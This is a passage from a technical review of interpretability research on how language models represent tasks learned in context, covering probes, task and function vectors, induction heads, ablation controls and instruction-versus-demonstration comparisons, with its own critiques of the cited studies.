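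The state for the next task seems to form later, at the comma between the answers. When Li and colleagues copied the state at that comma into the matching comma of a zero-shot prompt, the models got the next answer right 20–46% of the time, depending on the model. When they copied the state from the colon instead, accuracy was at most 0.4%. The comma's state hardly helped with the answers after that next one (at most 1.6%). Accuracy was still lower than when the same tasks appeared alone, and Li and colleagues suspect that the information is spread over the colon and the commas.

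This limits what a task state for a long answer can mean. A monitor that read only the state at the colon might report "antonym" and miss the product question. The state also depended on what came next. In a two-dimensional plot, the states for antonyms alone, three antonyms, and antonyms followed by another task were close together but distinct.

### Overlap and other limits

The readable information and the transferable state overlap at least partly. Li and colleagues trained probes on the layout tokens that did not restore performance, then tested them at the final colon in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The probes identified every task correctly except some of the list tasks, where accuracy was 75–81%. The information they had learned to read at those layout tokens was therefore also present at the colon.

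To estimate the overlap, Li and colleagues found the 20 directions along which the colon's states varied most. For most tasks, 40–60% of the probe's direction lay within these 20, but for most list tasks only 10–25% did. The directions that vary most need not be the part of the colon's state that makes patching work.

The difference between tokens sometimes also depended on where the state was inserted. The state from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks when inserted at the final colon. In Qwen3, the state from the final colon also worked when inserted at several other tokens.

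The paper notes that its method changes one token at one layer, so it would miss a task representation spread over several tokens or layers. Overwriting may also erase useful information from earlier layers. Function vectors avoid this problem and showed the same pattern in Qwen3, but the researchers could not get them to work in Gemma 3. The tasks tested are also simple and easy to divide into parts, unlike much ordinary language.

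### Compression in the middle layers

Probe accuracy near 100% cannot show whether states for the same task are moving closer together from one layer to the next. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured this directly. For each pair of tasks they computed

*ratio = (V₁ + V₂) / (2 · D²)*

V₁ and V₂ are the average squared distances of the states from their own task's mean, and D is the distance between the two means. If V₁ is 4, V₂ is 6 and D² is 20, the ratio (V₁ + V₂)/(2D²) is 10/40 = 0.25. These ratios were summed over all pairs of tasks. A low total means the states form tight, well-separated groups.

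Jiang and colleagues measured it at the last token of prompts for letter tasks (such as giving the next letter or the capital) and list tasks. The letter tasks used the same queries, so the query alone could not reveal the task. In Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder, the total fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. They interpret this as the model first compressing the demonstrations into a representation of the task, then expanding that representation as it forms the answer to the query. Mamba, which has no attention heads, showed the same pattern.

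Two comparisons suggest that the pattern is more than an effect of having many layers. It was absent in a randomly initialised model and grew stronger during training. It also disappeared when every input-output pair in the demonstrations was wrong. When up to 40% of the pairs were wrong, the tasks remained distinguishable and performance changed little.

Task vectors worked best when taken from the layer with the tightest groups. Researchers might therefore be able to find a good layer without patching every one. The match also fits the hypothesis that the model forms a task state at that layer, but it does not show that the tight grouping causes the transfer to work.

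### Decodability and performance

If a model first identifies a task and then performs it, its chance of a right answer depends on both steps. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, call these encoding and decoding. For a list of possible tasks, their framework amounts to

*P(answer | query, demonstrations) = Σ P(task | demonstrations) · P(answer | query, task)*

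The sum runs over the tasks.

Han and colleagues measured the first step without training a probe. They predicted each state's task from the most common task among the ten most similar states, and called the proportion of correct predictions *task decodability*. They chose tasks that were easy to confuse. One set asked for the first word of a given part of speech in a sentence, and the other applied logical operations such as AND and XOR to binary numbers. Each set also had a "null" class with random answers, which showed what the states looked like when there was no task to find.

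Llama-3.1-8B was generally more accurate on tasks with higher decodability. Its states for adjectives, prepositions and XOR overlapped with the null class, and it did poorly on all three. The correlation also held in Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Their attempts to improve performance show that the two measures can diverge. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages over each set of tasks, with four demonstrations per prompt.

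| Model or prompt | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Logical operations: decodability | Logical operations: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers retrained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers retrained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Improved prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

With the improved prompt, the part-of-speech tasks became almost perfectly decodable, but the model still got about two-thirds of its answers wrong. Retraining the last ten layers more than doubled accuracy on logical operations. It could not change decodability, because the states came from a middle layer that those ten layers do not affect.

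Retraining the first ten layers helped most, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that better encoding causes better performance. This is plausible, but retraining the early layers changes everything the later layers receive, not just how clearly the task is encoded.

Low decodability does not always mean that a model will fail at a task. Han and colleagues trained a small model on several kinds of regression, and it performed well on three of them even though its internal states for those three overlapped heavily. They suggest that one algorithm could solve all three, which would make separate representations unnecessary.

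### Features found without task labels

A probe can detect only the tasks that a researcher has listed. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large collection of directions, called features, without task labels. It is trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of these features. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues used this method on Gemma-1 2B in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025).

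Passing a task vector through the autoencoder gave mostly irrelevant features. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the features' weights to make the correct answers more probable while penalising the total weight. This step uses labelled examples, so only the collection of features is independent of the tasks. In Gemma-1 2B, the adjustment removed about 70% of the active features while preserving or improving the vector's effect.

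Some of the remaining features, which they call *task-execution features*, were active mainly just before the answer. In prompts like "hot → cold", about 90% of their activation fell on the arrows. The antonym feature also responded in ordinary text. In "hot and cold", it was active on "and", before the second word appeared. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the phrase has neither the layout nor the demonstrations of an antonym prompt. The feature might represent the second half of a contrasting pair rather than antonyms exactly, but it doesn't respond only to arrows. Adding a single execution feature to a zero-shot prompt usually helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones.

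The researchers also found *task-detection features*, with about 97% of their activation on the outputs in the demonstrations. These features seem to detect that an example of the task has just been completed. Removing them usually made the matching execution features much weaker, although the link was weak for two tasks, including naming a person's profession. So in this model, information about the task at earlier tokens helps produce the state just before the answer. This is a reason to doubt that the readable information in Li and colleagues' experiments had no effect, but the two studies used different models, and the detection features were active on answer words, not layout tokens.

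Kharlapenko and colleagues often found several competing features for one task. They looked for the connections between features in only one small model, which has 18 layers, and only from layer 10 onwards.

### Do relevant prompts improve representations?

A probe can also test whether an instruction makes the information needed for a task easier to read from the activations. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) placed film reviews, news articles and other texts after relevant instructions, irrelevant instructions or random words. They then trained probes to predict properties such as whether a review was positive. They found no consistent pattern, although they had expected relevant instructions to help most. Random words sometimes improved the probe's accuracy, and relevant instructions sometimes lowered it.

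The result is a reason not to assume that a prompt works by improving the representation of the whole text. But it is weak evidence about current models, because the study used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small and were not trained to follow instructions. The study also mostly averaged activations over many tokens in the last one or two layers. If the useful state forms at one token in a middle layer, as Li and colleagues' results suggest, this method could easily miss it.

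### Judging a probing claim

In Harding's terms, a probe that reads the task on new prompts satisfies the information condition but leaves the use condition open. Before accepting a probing claim, a reader should ask:

- Would a classifier that saw only the words and layout of the prompt do as well?
- Do the tasks have similar inputs and answers, and how often would guessing be right?
- Did the test prompts use new word pairs and at least one layout that was absent from training?
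- How accurate is the same probe with arbitrary labels, or on an untrained model?
- Does the result hold for several wordings, with the layer chosen on separate data?
- If the claim is that the model uses the information, what happened when researchers changed or removed it?

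## Removing components to see whether the task fails

Either of Adler and colleagues' two sets of heads could make Gemma-2-2B produce antonyms, but the model may depend on neither when it completes "hot: cold; big: small; clean:" without intervention. To find out, researchers disable some heads and check whether the model still answers "dirty". This method, called *ablation*, addresses Harding's use condition.

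### What to put in place of a head's output

The simplest method sets an attention head's output to zero, but this can make the answers worse just by pushing the model's activations outside their normal range. *Mean ablation* instead replaces the output with the head's average output over a collection of texts.

If an ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of texts, the choice of texts determines what the ablation removes. Suppose a head adds the instruction "find the opposite" to the model's state at the final colon. The head's average output over antonym prompts would still contain that instruction, so the model would still do the task. Todd and colleagues build function vectors from such averages. An average over prompts for many tasks removes what is particular to antonyms but keeps what the tasks share, such as the layout, and an average over ordinary text removes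 both.

Removing almost any group of heads does some harm. Researchers therefore also remove an equal number of random heads, preferably from the same layers, since some layers matter more than others. The figure to look at is

*specific loss = accuracy without the random heads − accuracy without the chosen heads*

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) combines this control with a decoding test. It selects heads from whose outputs the hidden context behind a sequence can be decoded with more than 85% accuracy, then sets them to zero. This worsened the models' predictions much more than zeroing the same number of random heads, which made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The predictions evidently depended on the selected heads, but zeroing a head removes everything it writes, so the result does not show that they depended on the particular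 information the test decoded.

### The induction head, step by step

Among mechanisms for continuing a surface pattern, researchers understand the induction circuit best. Suppose a model reads "lamp river coin fog lamp". The words have no meaningful order, but the sequence seems to be starting again, so "river" is a good guess. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, describe how the circuit arrives at it:

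1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* at "river" adds the information that the token before it was "lamp".
2. In a later layer, the *induction head* at the second "lamp" computes a query that matches any position marked "preceded by lamp". "River" matches, so the head attends to it.
3. The head copies "river" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

The circuit needs at least two layers, because the induction head reads what the previous-token head has written. It needs no knowledge of lamps or rivers and works equally well on random tokens. Researchers use this to find induction heads. They feed the model a random sequence twice and compute

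*induction score = average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time*

A score of 1 would mean that the head always attends entirely to that token. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. The score measures only where a head attends, so a head with a high score may not copy the token or influence the answer.

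### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction on repeated sequences of 50 random tokens. Their function-vector score was Todd and colleagues' indirect effect, averaged over tasks. They used 26 tasks to choose which heads to ablate and another 19 to measure accuracy, all with ten demonstrations per prompt.

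The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and the reverse was also true. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove some that carry task information.

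Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this problem and removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing their outputs with averages over the task prompts. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, followed by induction heads and then random heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared any induction head that was also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

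The comparison isn't quite even, because Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads for their effect on answers to this kind of prompt, but induction heads for where they attend in random text. We should therefore expect removing the function-vector heads to do more damage, even with separate tasks for selection and testing. This problem doesn't affect the more surprising finding, that most induction heads were no more important than random ones.

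It also conflicts with the earlier view that induction heads drive in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt trace much of the conflict to how researchers measured in-context learning. Earlier work compared the model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of ordinary text to measure how much the extra context helped. In models of at least 345 million parameters, that measure depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. Ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases, so a model can gain a lot from copying them without getting better at inferring a task from examples.

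### Where removing induction heads does hurt

Crosbie and Shutova found much larger effects. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary sentences. In most of their pattern tasks, the model had to label a sequence "Foo" if it followed a rule and "Bar" if it was random. In another, it had to distinguish pairs like "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs like "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession). The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten demonstrations.

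| Task | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Their induction pattern blocked | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, as in X H X H | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Recursion, as in V D D D | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| Centre-embedding, as in V G M G V | 80.4% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 74.6% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |

For repetition, the specific loss is 85.9 − 59.7 = 26.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the gap between the intact model's accuracy and chance (about 50%). Accuracy on the word pairs barely fell at this level of removal, but it dropped to 69.4% when Crosbie and Shutova removed 3% of the heads.

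In the fourth column the heads stayed in place, but each token could no longer attend to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. This hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, so in these tasks the heads' contribution depended on that attention pattern. But blocking the pattern also stops the final colon from attending to the demonstrations' labels, since each label follows a colon. A function-vector head would presumably need to attend to those labels too, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the important heads copied a label or extracted a task.

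Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude heads with high function-vector scores from their ablations, which may partly explain why they disagree with Yin and Steinhardt. The tasks probably matter too. When the possible answers are "Foo" and "Bar", both appear in the prompt, so a head that copies from earlier examples can supply one of them, whereas copying gives a wrong answer for antonyms.

### Do models need induction heads on the way?

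Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Accuracy with demonstrations began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared.

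Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that a model first learns to copy and then turns some of its copying heads into more abstract function-vector heads. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They think this second explanation fits less well with the damage done by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

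The order of events in training does not show that the early stage was necessary. Şahin and colleagues tested this by training a billion-parameter model with a reduced training signal for copying. They left a token out of the training loss whenever the model could have predicted it by finding an earlier occurrence of the same two-token sequence, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, the control scored 93.5% on repetition, almost the same as the ordinary model, while the model trained with the reduced copying signal scored 13.3%.

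With five demonstrations, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% on 34 tasks whose answers the model must generate rather than copy from the input, such as naming a capital. The model trained without the copying signal averaged 19.5%. When no demonstration had the same answer as the query, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the other model 22.1%, so part of the ordinary model's earlier success came from copying. Function-vector heads still developed in the model trained without the copying signal and still mattered for its answers.

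Strong induction heads therefore don't seem to be a necessary stage. But the model could still copy to some extent, so weak induction heads may have been enough. Both models were also poor at most of the tasks, and a larger model might develop differently.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A head might also copy a word's meaning without copying its spelling. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output at the position just before "w" and measured the effect on the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. A head that copied one token at a time would promote only "w", so a head that also promotes "ax" is probably copying the whole word. They call heads that promote the later token *concept induction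 heads*, and heads that copy one token at a time *token induction heads*.

To test what each kind of head does, they gave models a list of ten words followed by a second list that the model had to continue. The second list contained the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads impaired the translation, synonym and antonym tasks but not word-for-word copying. Removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left the other tasks largely unharmed. Without its 32 strongest token heads, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, which include many common antonyms.

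If a model loses its concept heads and can no longer find the opposite of "clean", the likely reason is that "clean" never reached the place where the model forms its answer. A translation experiment by Feucht and colleagues is evidence against concept heads holding the antonym task itself. They took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. When they patched function-vector heads between translation prompts instead, the output language changed but the word's meaning stayed the same. So concept heads carry the word, and function-vector heads carry at least part of the task.

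### Recognition heads and learning heads

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* looks for separate heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues distinguished by changing labels. It scores each head using the unembedding directions of the labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The recognition score is the length of the part of the head's output that lies in the space these directions span. The learning score is how much that part favours the correct label over the others.

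For seven classification datasets, the paper removed the top 3% of each kind of head from Llama-3-8B and measured how often the model answered with any of the demonstrated labels. Without the recognition heads, this proportion fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, the proportion fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30, so the model still usually answered with one of the demonstrated labels but chose the wrong one more often.

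Two further tests support the division between recognition heads and learning heads. The first scrambled the letters in each demonstration's text, which left no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made little difference, but removing the recognition heads still greatly harmed performance. The second replaced the usual labels with digits. Removing heads chosen for the original labels then had much less effect, while removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy.

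Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads, and the two groups overlapped considerably. This helps to explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, because all their answers were labels from the prompt. (The paper also credits Yin and Steinhardt with finding strong overlap between induction and function-vector heads, but the overlap they found was small or absent.)

The word "recognition" is too strong here, however. The method picks the heads that write most strongly along the label directions, so we would expect the model to produce fewer labels without them. A head that copied "positive" and "negative" from the prompt would score well without representing the task of judging sentiment. The antonym task has no fixed set of labels, so the recognition score has no obvious meaning for it.

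Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, apply the same distinction to task vectors. They subtract the model's average state on bare queries from its average state on prompts with demonstrations or an instruction, and divide the difference:

*task vector = recognition part + learning part + remainder*

The recognition part lies along the sum of the label directions, and the learning part contrasts the correct label with the others. On two tasks with two labels each, inserting the recognition part alone changed how strongly the model favored the labels over all other words, but hardly affected the choice between them. Inserting the learning part alone changed that choice and also affected how strongly the model favored labels in general.

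They then searched for the best strength for each part while keeping the remainder fixed. In Llama-3.2-1B, a film-review vector made from an instruction had 11.2% accuracy on new reviews before this adjustment and 79.6% after it. The accuracy of a vector made from demonstrations rose only from 80.4% to 82.8%. The first gain is inflated because they compared the two versions at the layer that best suited the adjusted vector. Adjusting random parts of the vector sometimes improved accuracy too, but less reliably.

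Horiba and colleagues accept that these effects do not prove that they have isolated the processes of recognition and learning. There is a more basic doubt about the learning part, because it is one fixed vector for the whole task, while the correct label differs from review to review. By itself, the vector can only favour the same label every time. To choose correctly, the model must combine it with information about each review, which may come from the query's own state or from later layers.

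### Heads that oppose the right answer

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found groups of heads whose removal improved the answers, whereas removing the important heads discussed so far made them worse. The study used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled "A" or "B" according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair to label. In the *hierarchical* family of rules, the rule might be that the sum exceeds 7 or that the two numbers are equal. In the *modular* family, the rule is that the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

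Wang first selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the demonstrations' labels. He then compared prompts that had the same query but different rules, to find out whether each head pushed towards the right label or away from it. He calls the two groups *writers* and *cancellers*, and here they will be supporters and suppressors. His measure is the model's log-odds for the right answer:

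*R = log P(right label) − log P(wrong label)*

In the 410-million-parameter model on hierarchical rules, he found eight supporters and six suppressors. The average changes in R after zeroing them on 500 new prompts were:

| Heads removed | Change in R | Effect on the odds of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight supporters | −0.25 | about 22% lower |
| Six suppressors | +0.29 | about 33% higher |
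| Expected total | −0.25 + 0.29 = +0.04 | about 4% higher |
| All fourteen together, as measured | 0.00 | no change |

Someone who removed these heads only as a group would see no effect and might conclude that none of them mattered. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, can also mislead, because most of the heads on the list may be suppressors.

Zeroing the outputs of the suppressor heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. The next table compares this with replacing those outputs by their averages over the task's prompts.

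| Rule family and model | Intact | Suppressors zeroed | Suppressors averaged | Supporters zeroed | Supporters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6% | 60.0% | 61.8% | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8% | 65.4% | 62.8% | 53.6% | 56.2% |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6% | 59.0% | 58.4% | 54.8% | 59.6% |
| Modular, 1B | 54.6% | 58.2% | 56.4% | 31.2% | 63.4% |
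| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2% | 59.8% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

Removing suppressors by averaging no longer helps in every case, and removing *supporters* this way improves accuracy on all the modular tasks. In the 1B model, the two ways of removing the same eight supporters gave accuracies of 31.2% and 63.4%. The average log-odds fell with both methods, so accuracy and log-odds can move in opposite directions.

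The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the intact models performed poorly on these tasks. Most of the rules are true of fewer than half the number pairs. If every pair and every rule is equally common, always giving the label for "the rule does not hold" would score about 61% on the hierarchical family and 71% on the modular one, and none of the intact models beat those scores. Some of the improvement might therefore come from giving the more common label more often rather than from using the rule better. Wang's tests of individual heads are less open to this objection because they compare different rules for the same query.

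The names describe what a head does in one task. When Wang zeroed the six hierarchical suppressors on antonym prompts, the score of the correct antonym fell by 1.56, so the group supported the right answer on these prompts. Wang also cites earlier work on heads that suppress words that other components have predicted too strongly. Such a head can improve a model's predictions overall while making some answers worse.

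### Backup components and general damage

A model may keep its accuracy after an ablation because another part of the model compensates. Ferrando and colleagues warned of this for interventions in general, and Wang cites experiments in which later components changed their activity to make up for a missing one. Suppose a model gets 80% of antonyms right. Removing head A lowers this to 78%, and removing head B lowers it to 79%, so neither seems important. But if removing both lowers accuracy to 25%, the loss is 55 points, not the 3 we would expect from adding the separate losses. This suggests that each head can compensate for the loss of the other.

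In Wang's experiments, the joint effects on log-odds were within 0.09 of the sums of the separate effects in all six settings, so there is little sign that supporters and suppressors compensate for each other. Other parts of the network could still have compensated for either group. Feucht and colleagues found clearer redundancy in their models, which could still copy English words after losing either token heads or concept heads because each kind was enough for that task. The two sets of heads in Gemma-2-2B may be similarly redundant, which researchers could test by removing each set separately and then both together.

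Ablation tests whether a model can perform a task without a component, not whether the component contributes when the model is intact. Even a large loss in performance cannot show that the removed heads are the only mechanism involved, as Crosbie and Shutova point out.

A large drop in performance may also reflect general damage, for instance if the removed head helps the model read words. One check is whether accuracy falls as much on prompts without demonstrations. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments on ordinary classification tasks, removing induction heads usually lowered accuracy more with ten demonstrations than with none, which suggests a specific effect on learning from examples. The difference between the two accuracies can mislead if reported alone. In one InternLM2-20B test, removing random heads seemed to reduce the benefit of demonstrations more than removing induction heads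 did, partly because accuracy without demonstrations had gone up.

Researchers can also check whether the model can still translate the same words. Concept heads fail this check because removing them also damages translation. But function-vector heads would probably fail it too, even if they represent tasks, because Todd and colleagues' method selects the same heads for every task and only their outputs differ. A fairer test would change the outputs without disabling the heads. On antonym prompts, researchers could first replace the heads' outputs with averages over many different tasks, which should make the model fail. They could then use averages over other antonym prompts, which should restore the right answers. If accuracy recovered only with the antonym averages, general damage could not explain the failure.

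## Comparing instructions with demonstrations

If a model represents the antonym task itself, the instruction "Give the opposite of: clean" and the demonstrations "hot: cold; big: small; clean:" should put it in much the same state before it answers "dirty". Researchers can check whether the same attention heads contribute to the answer under both prompts, whether those heads produce similar outputs, and whether the model still gives antonyms when a state from one kind of prompt replaces a state from the other.

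Two groups have compared instructions with demonstrations across many tasks, and their main results seem to disagree. Davidson and colleagues found that the two rely mostly on different attention heads, while Yang and colleagues found that they share nearly three-quarters of the heads studied.

### An instruction with the task taken out

Davidson and colleagues adapted Todd and colleagues' function vectors to instructions. The method selects attention heads using an uninformative baseline, a prompt that resembles the real one but does not specify the task. Shuffled demonstrations work well because they keep the words, layout and length of the correct prompt. Instructions have no equivalent baseline. Scrambling "Give the opposite of" leaves the word "opposite" in the prompt, and deleting the whole instruction removes not only the task but also the other effects of having an instruction, such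 as the extra length.

Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced each instruction with text of about the same length and probability under the model. They used three kinds of replacement, illustrated below for the instruction "Create an opposing term".

| Replacement | Example | What the replacement removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with matching probabilities | "Success bearings line example" | The task and ordinary grammar |
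| Text from Wikipedia | "The adult cattle egret" | The task |
| An instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" | The antonym task, but not the presence of a task |

The first two baselines contain no request, so they may pick out heads that respond to any task. The third is closer to what we want to test, but it also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, so a head could score well by weakening the plural task without supplying the antonym task. The selected heads were similar across the baselines, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the results over all three.

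### Function vectors from instructions

The experiments covered about 50 of Todd and colleagues' datasets and 12 Llama and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, was given examples of each task and generated short and long instructions for it. For every model and task, the researchers kept the five instructions that worked best.

They then used Todd and colleagues' method to build separate function vectors for instructions and demonstrations. For each prompt style, they used the 20 attention heads with the largest indirect effects.

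In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50%. With the instructions themselves, accuracy was 83–85% in the post-trained 3B and 8B Llama models (which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and give better responses). So the vectors recovered much, but not all, of the instructions' effect. They worked poorly in the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, where a third of the way up the model seems to be the wrong depth.

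Davidson and colleagues tested demonstration vectors mainly on prompts with ten shuffled demonstrations, and instruction vectors on bare prompts. When they swapped the tests, both kinds of vector performed worse, and the drop was larger for instruction vectors. This is some evidence that the vectors are not interchangeable. But a shuffled prompt contains misleading pairs, and the researchers had chosen the demonstration heads for their ability to overcome them.

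### How many heads the two styles share

The top 20 heads for each style had seven in common in each of the two Llama-3.2-3B models and four in each of the two Llama-3.1-8B models. Most of the heads differ, but the overlap is well above chance. Two random sets of 20 would share about 0.6 heads on average in the 3B models, which have 672 heads (20 × 20 / 672), and about 0.4 in the 8B models, which have 1,024.

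A cut-off at 20 also suits demonstrations better than instructions. In the four main models, the average effect of the top 20 heads was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for demonstrations as for instructions. For the top 100 heads, the ratio was only 1.8 to 3.4. Instructions seem to spread their effect over more heads, so a list of 20 captures less of it. Small changes can also reorder the list when many heads have similar scores, but this is probably not the main reason for the low overlap, because the instruction lists changed little between short and long instructions.

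Davidson and colleagues also compared the shared heads' average outputs. The outputs for demonstrations and instructions were generally more alike in later layers, but the outputs for short and long instructions resembled each other more than either resembled the outputs for demonstrations. Even a shared head may therefore do something slightly different for each style of prompt.

### Mixing heads and activations

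To test whether the two sets of heads do the same job, Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors. For antonyms, they could take the heads selected with instructions but sum those heads' average outputs on demonstration prompts, or do the reverse. If both prompt styles used the same mechanism, swapping which style supplied the heads and which supplied the activations should make little difference.

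All the mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones. In most comparisons, vectors that combined instruction heads with demonstration activations did better than those that combined demonstration heads with instruction activations. In control tests, vectors built from heads with almost no effect left accuracy at its baseline, and vectors built from heads with the most negative effects often lowered it.

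They explain the asymmetry with the indirect effects below, which I converted to percentage points of probability. Each figure is the average for one set of 20 heads.

| Heads selected with | Tested on | Llama-3.2-3B | 3B, post-trained | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 1.39 | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.47 |
| Instructions | Demonstrations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
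| Instructions | Instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Demonstrations | Instructions | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

In the post-trained 3B model, instruction heads had an effect of 0.41 on demonstration prompts, compared with 0.27 for demonstration heads on instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the model follows instructions using heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, and that the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

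However, the asymmetry reverses in all four models when the effects are compared as proportions. On demonstration prompts, the instruction heads achieved 16% of the demonstration heads' effect (0.41 of 2.56). On instruction prompts, the demonstration heads achieved 37% of the instruction heads' effect (0.27 of 0.72). The accuracy of the mixed vectors doesn't resolve this, because the two mixtures differ in their activations as well as their heads, and demonstration activations may carry a stronger signal.

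### Adding both vectors at once

Another way to test whether the two vectors carry different information is to add both to the same bare or shuffled prompt. In three of the four main models, this worked better than adding either vector alone, so the vectors evidently did not interfere with each other, even though they came from separate procedures. The exception was again the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B.

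But adding two vectors also makes a larger change than adding one, so Davidson and colleagues tried adding the same vector twice. For some models and tests, this did about as well as adding two different vectors. Doubling was less effective when they used the best layer for each model, or when they tested a vector on the kind of prompt that did not match it. They conclude that some of the benefit comes from the strength of the intervention, but leave open how much.

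Doubling a single vector is also an inexact control, because the result can be longer than the sum of two vectors. If two equally long vectors are at right angles, for example, their sum is only about 1.4 times as long as each. A fairer comparison would scale each single vector to the length of the sum, or try several lengths and compare the best results.

### What post-training changes

Instruction vectors generally worked better in post-trained models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo-2 models from several stages of training, so Davidson and colleagues could see which stages produced the improvement. Demonstration vectors worked in all four versions of the 7B model. Instruction vectors were weaker in the base model and improved after training on example responses, and again after training on preferences between responses. The last stage, reinforcement learning,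 made little difference.

The base model could perform the tasks from an instruction, but the method extracted a less effective vector from it. With the five best instructions for each task, it averaged 82% across tasks, compared with 83–84% for the later versions, so poor instruction following doesn't seem to explain the difference. Perhaps post-training concentrates the information in fewer heads, or moves it to a place where adding a vector works better.

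In the base Llama models, the heads used only for instructions were several layers deeper than the demonstration heads. Post-training shifted them to almost the same depth as the demonstration heads but did not change the number of heads used for both instructions and demonstrations.

Davidson and colleagues also inserted instruction vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models. In three cases, accuracy rose nearly to the level of the post-trained model, but in the Llama-3.2 models the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Where the transfer worked, the base model's later layers could already use the inserted vector, even though the method had not found an equally good one in the base model itself.

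### Switching off one style

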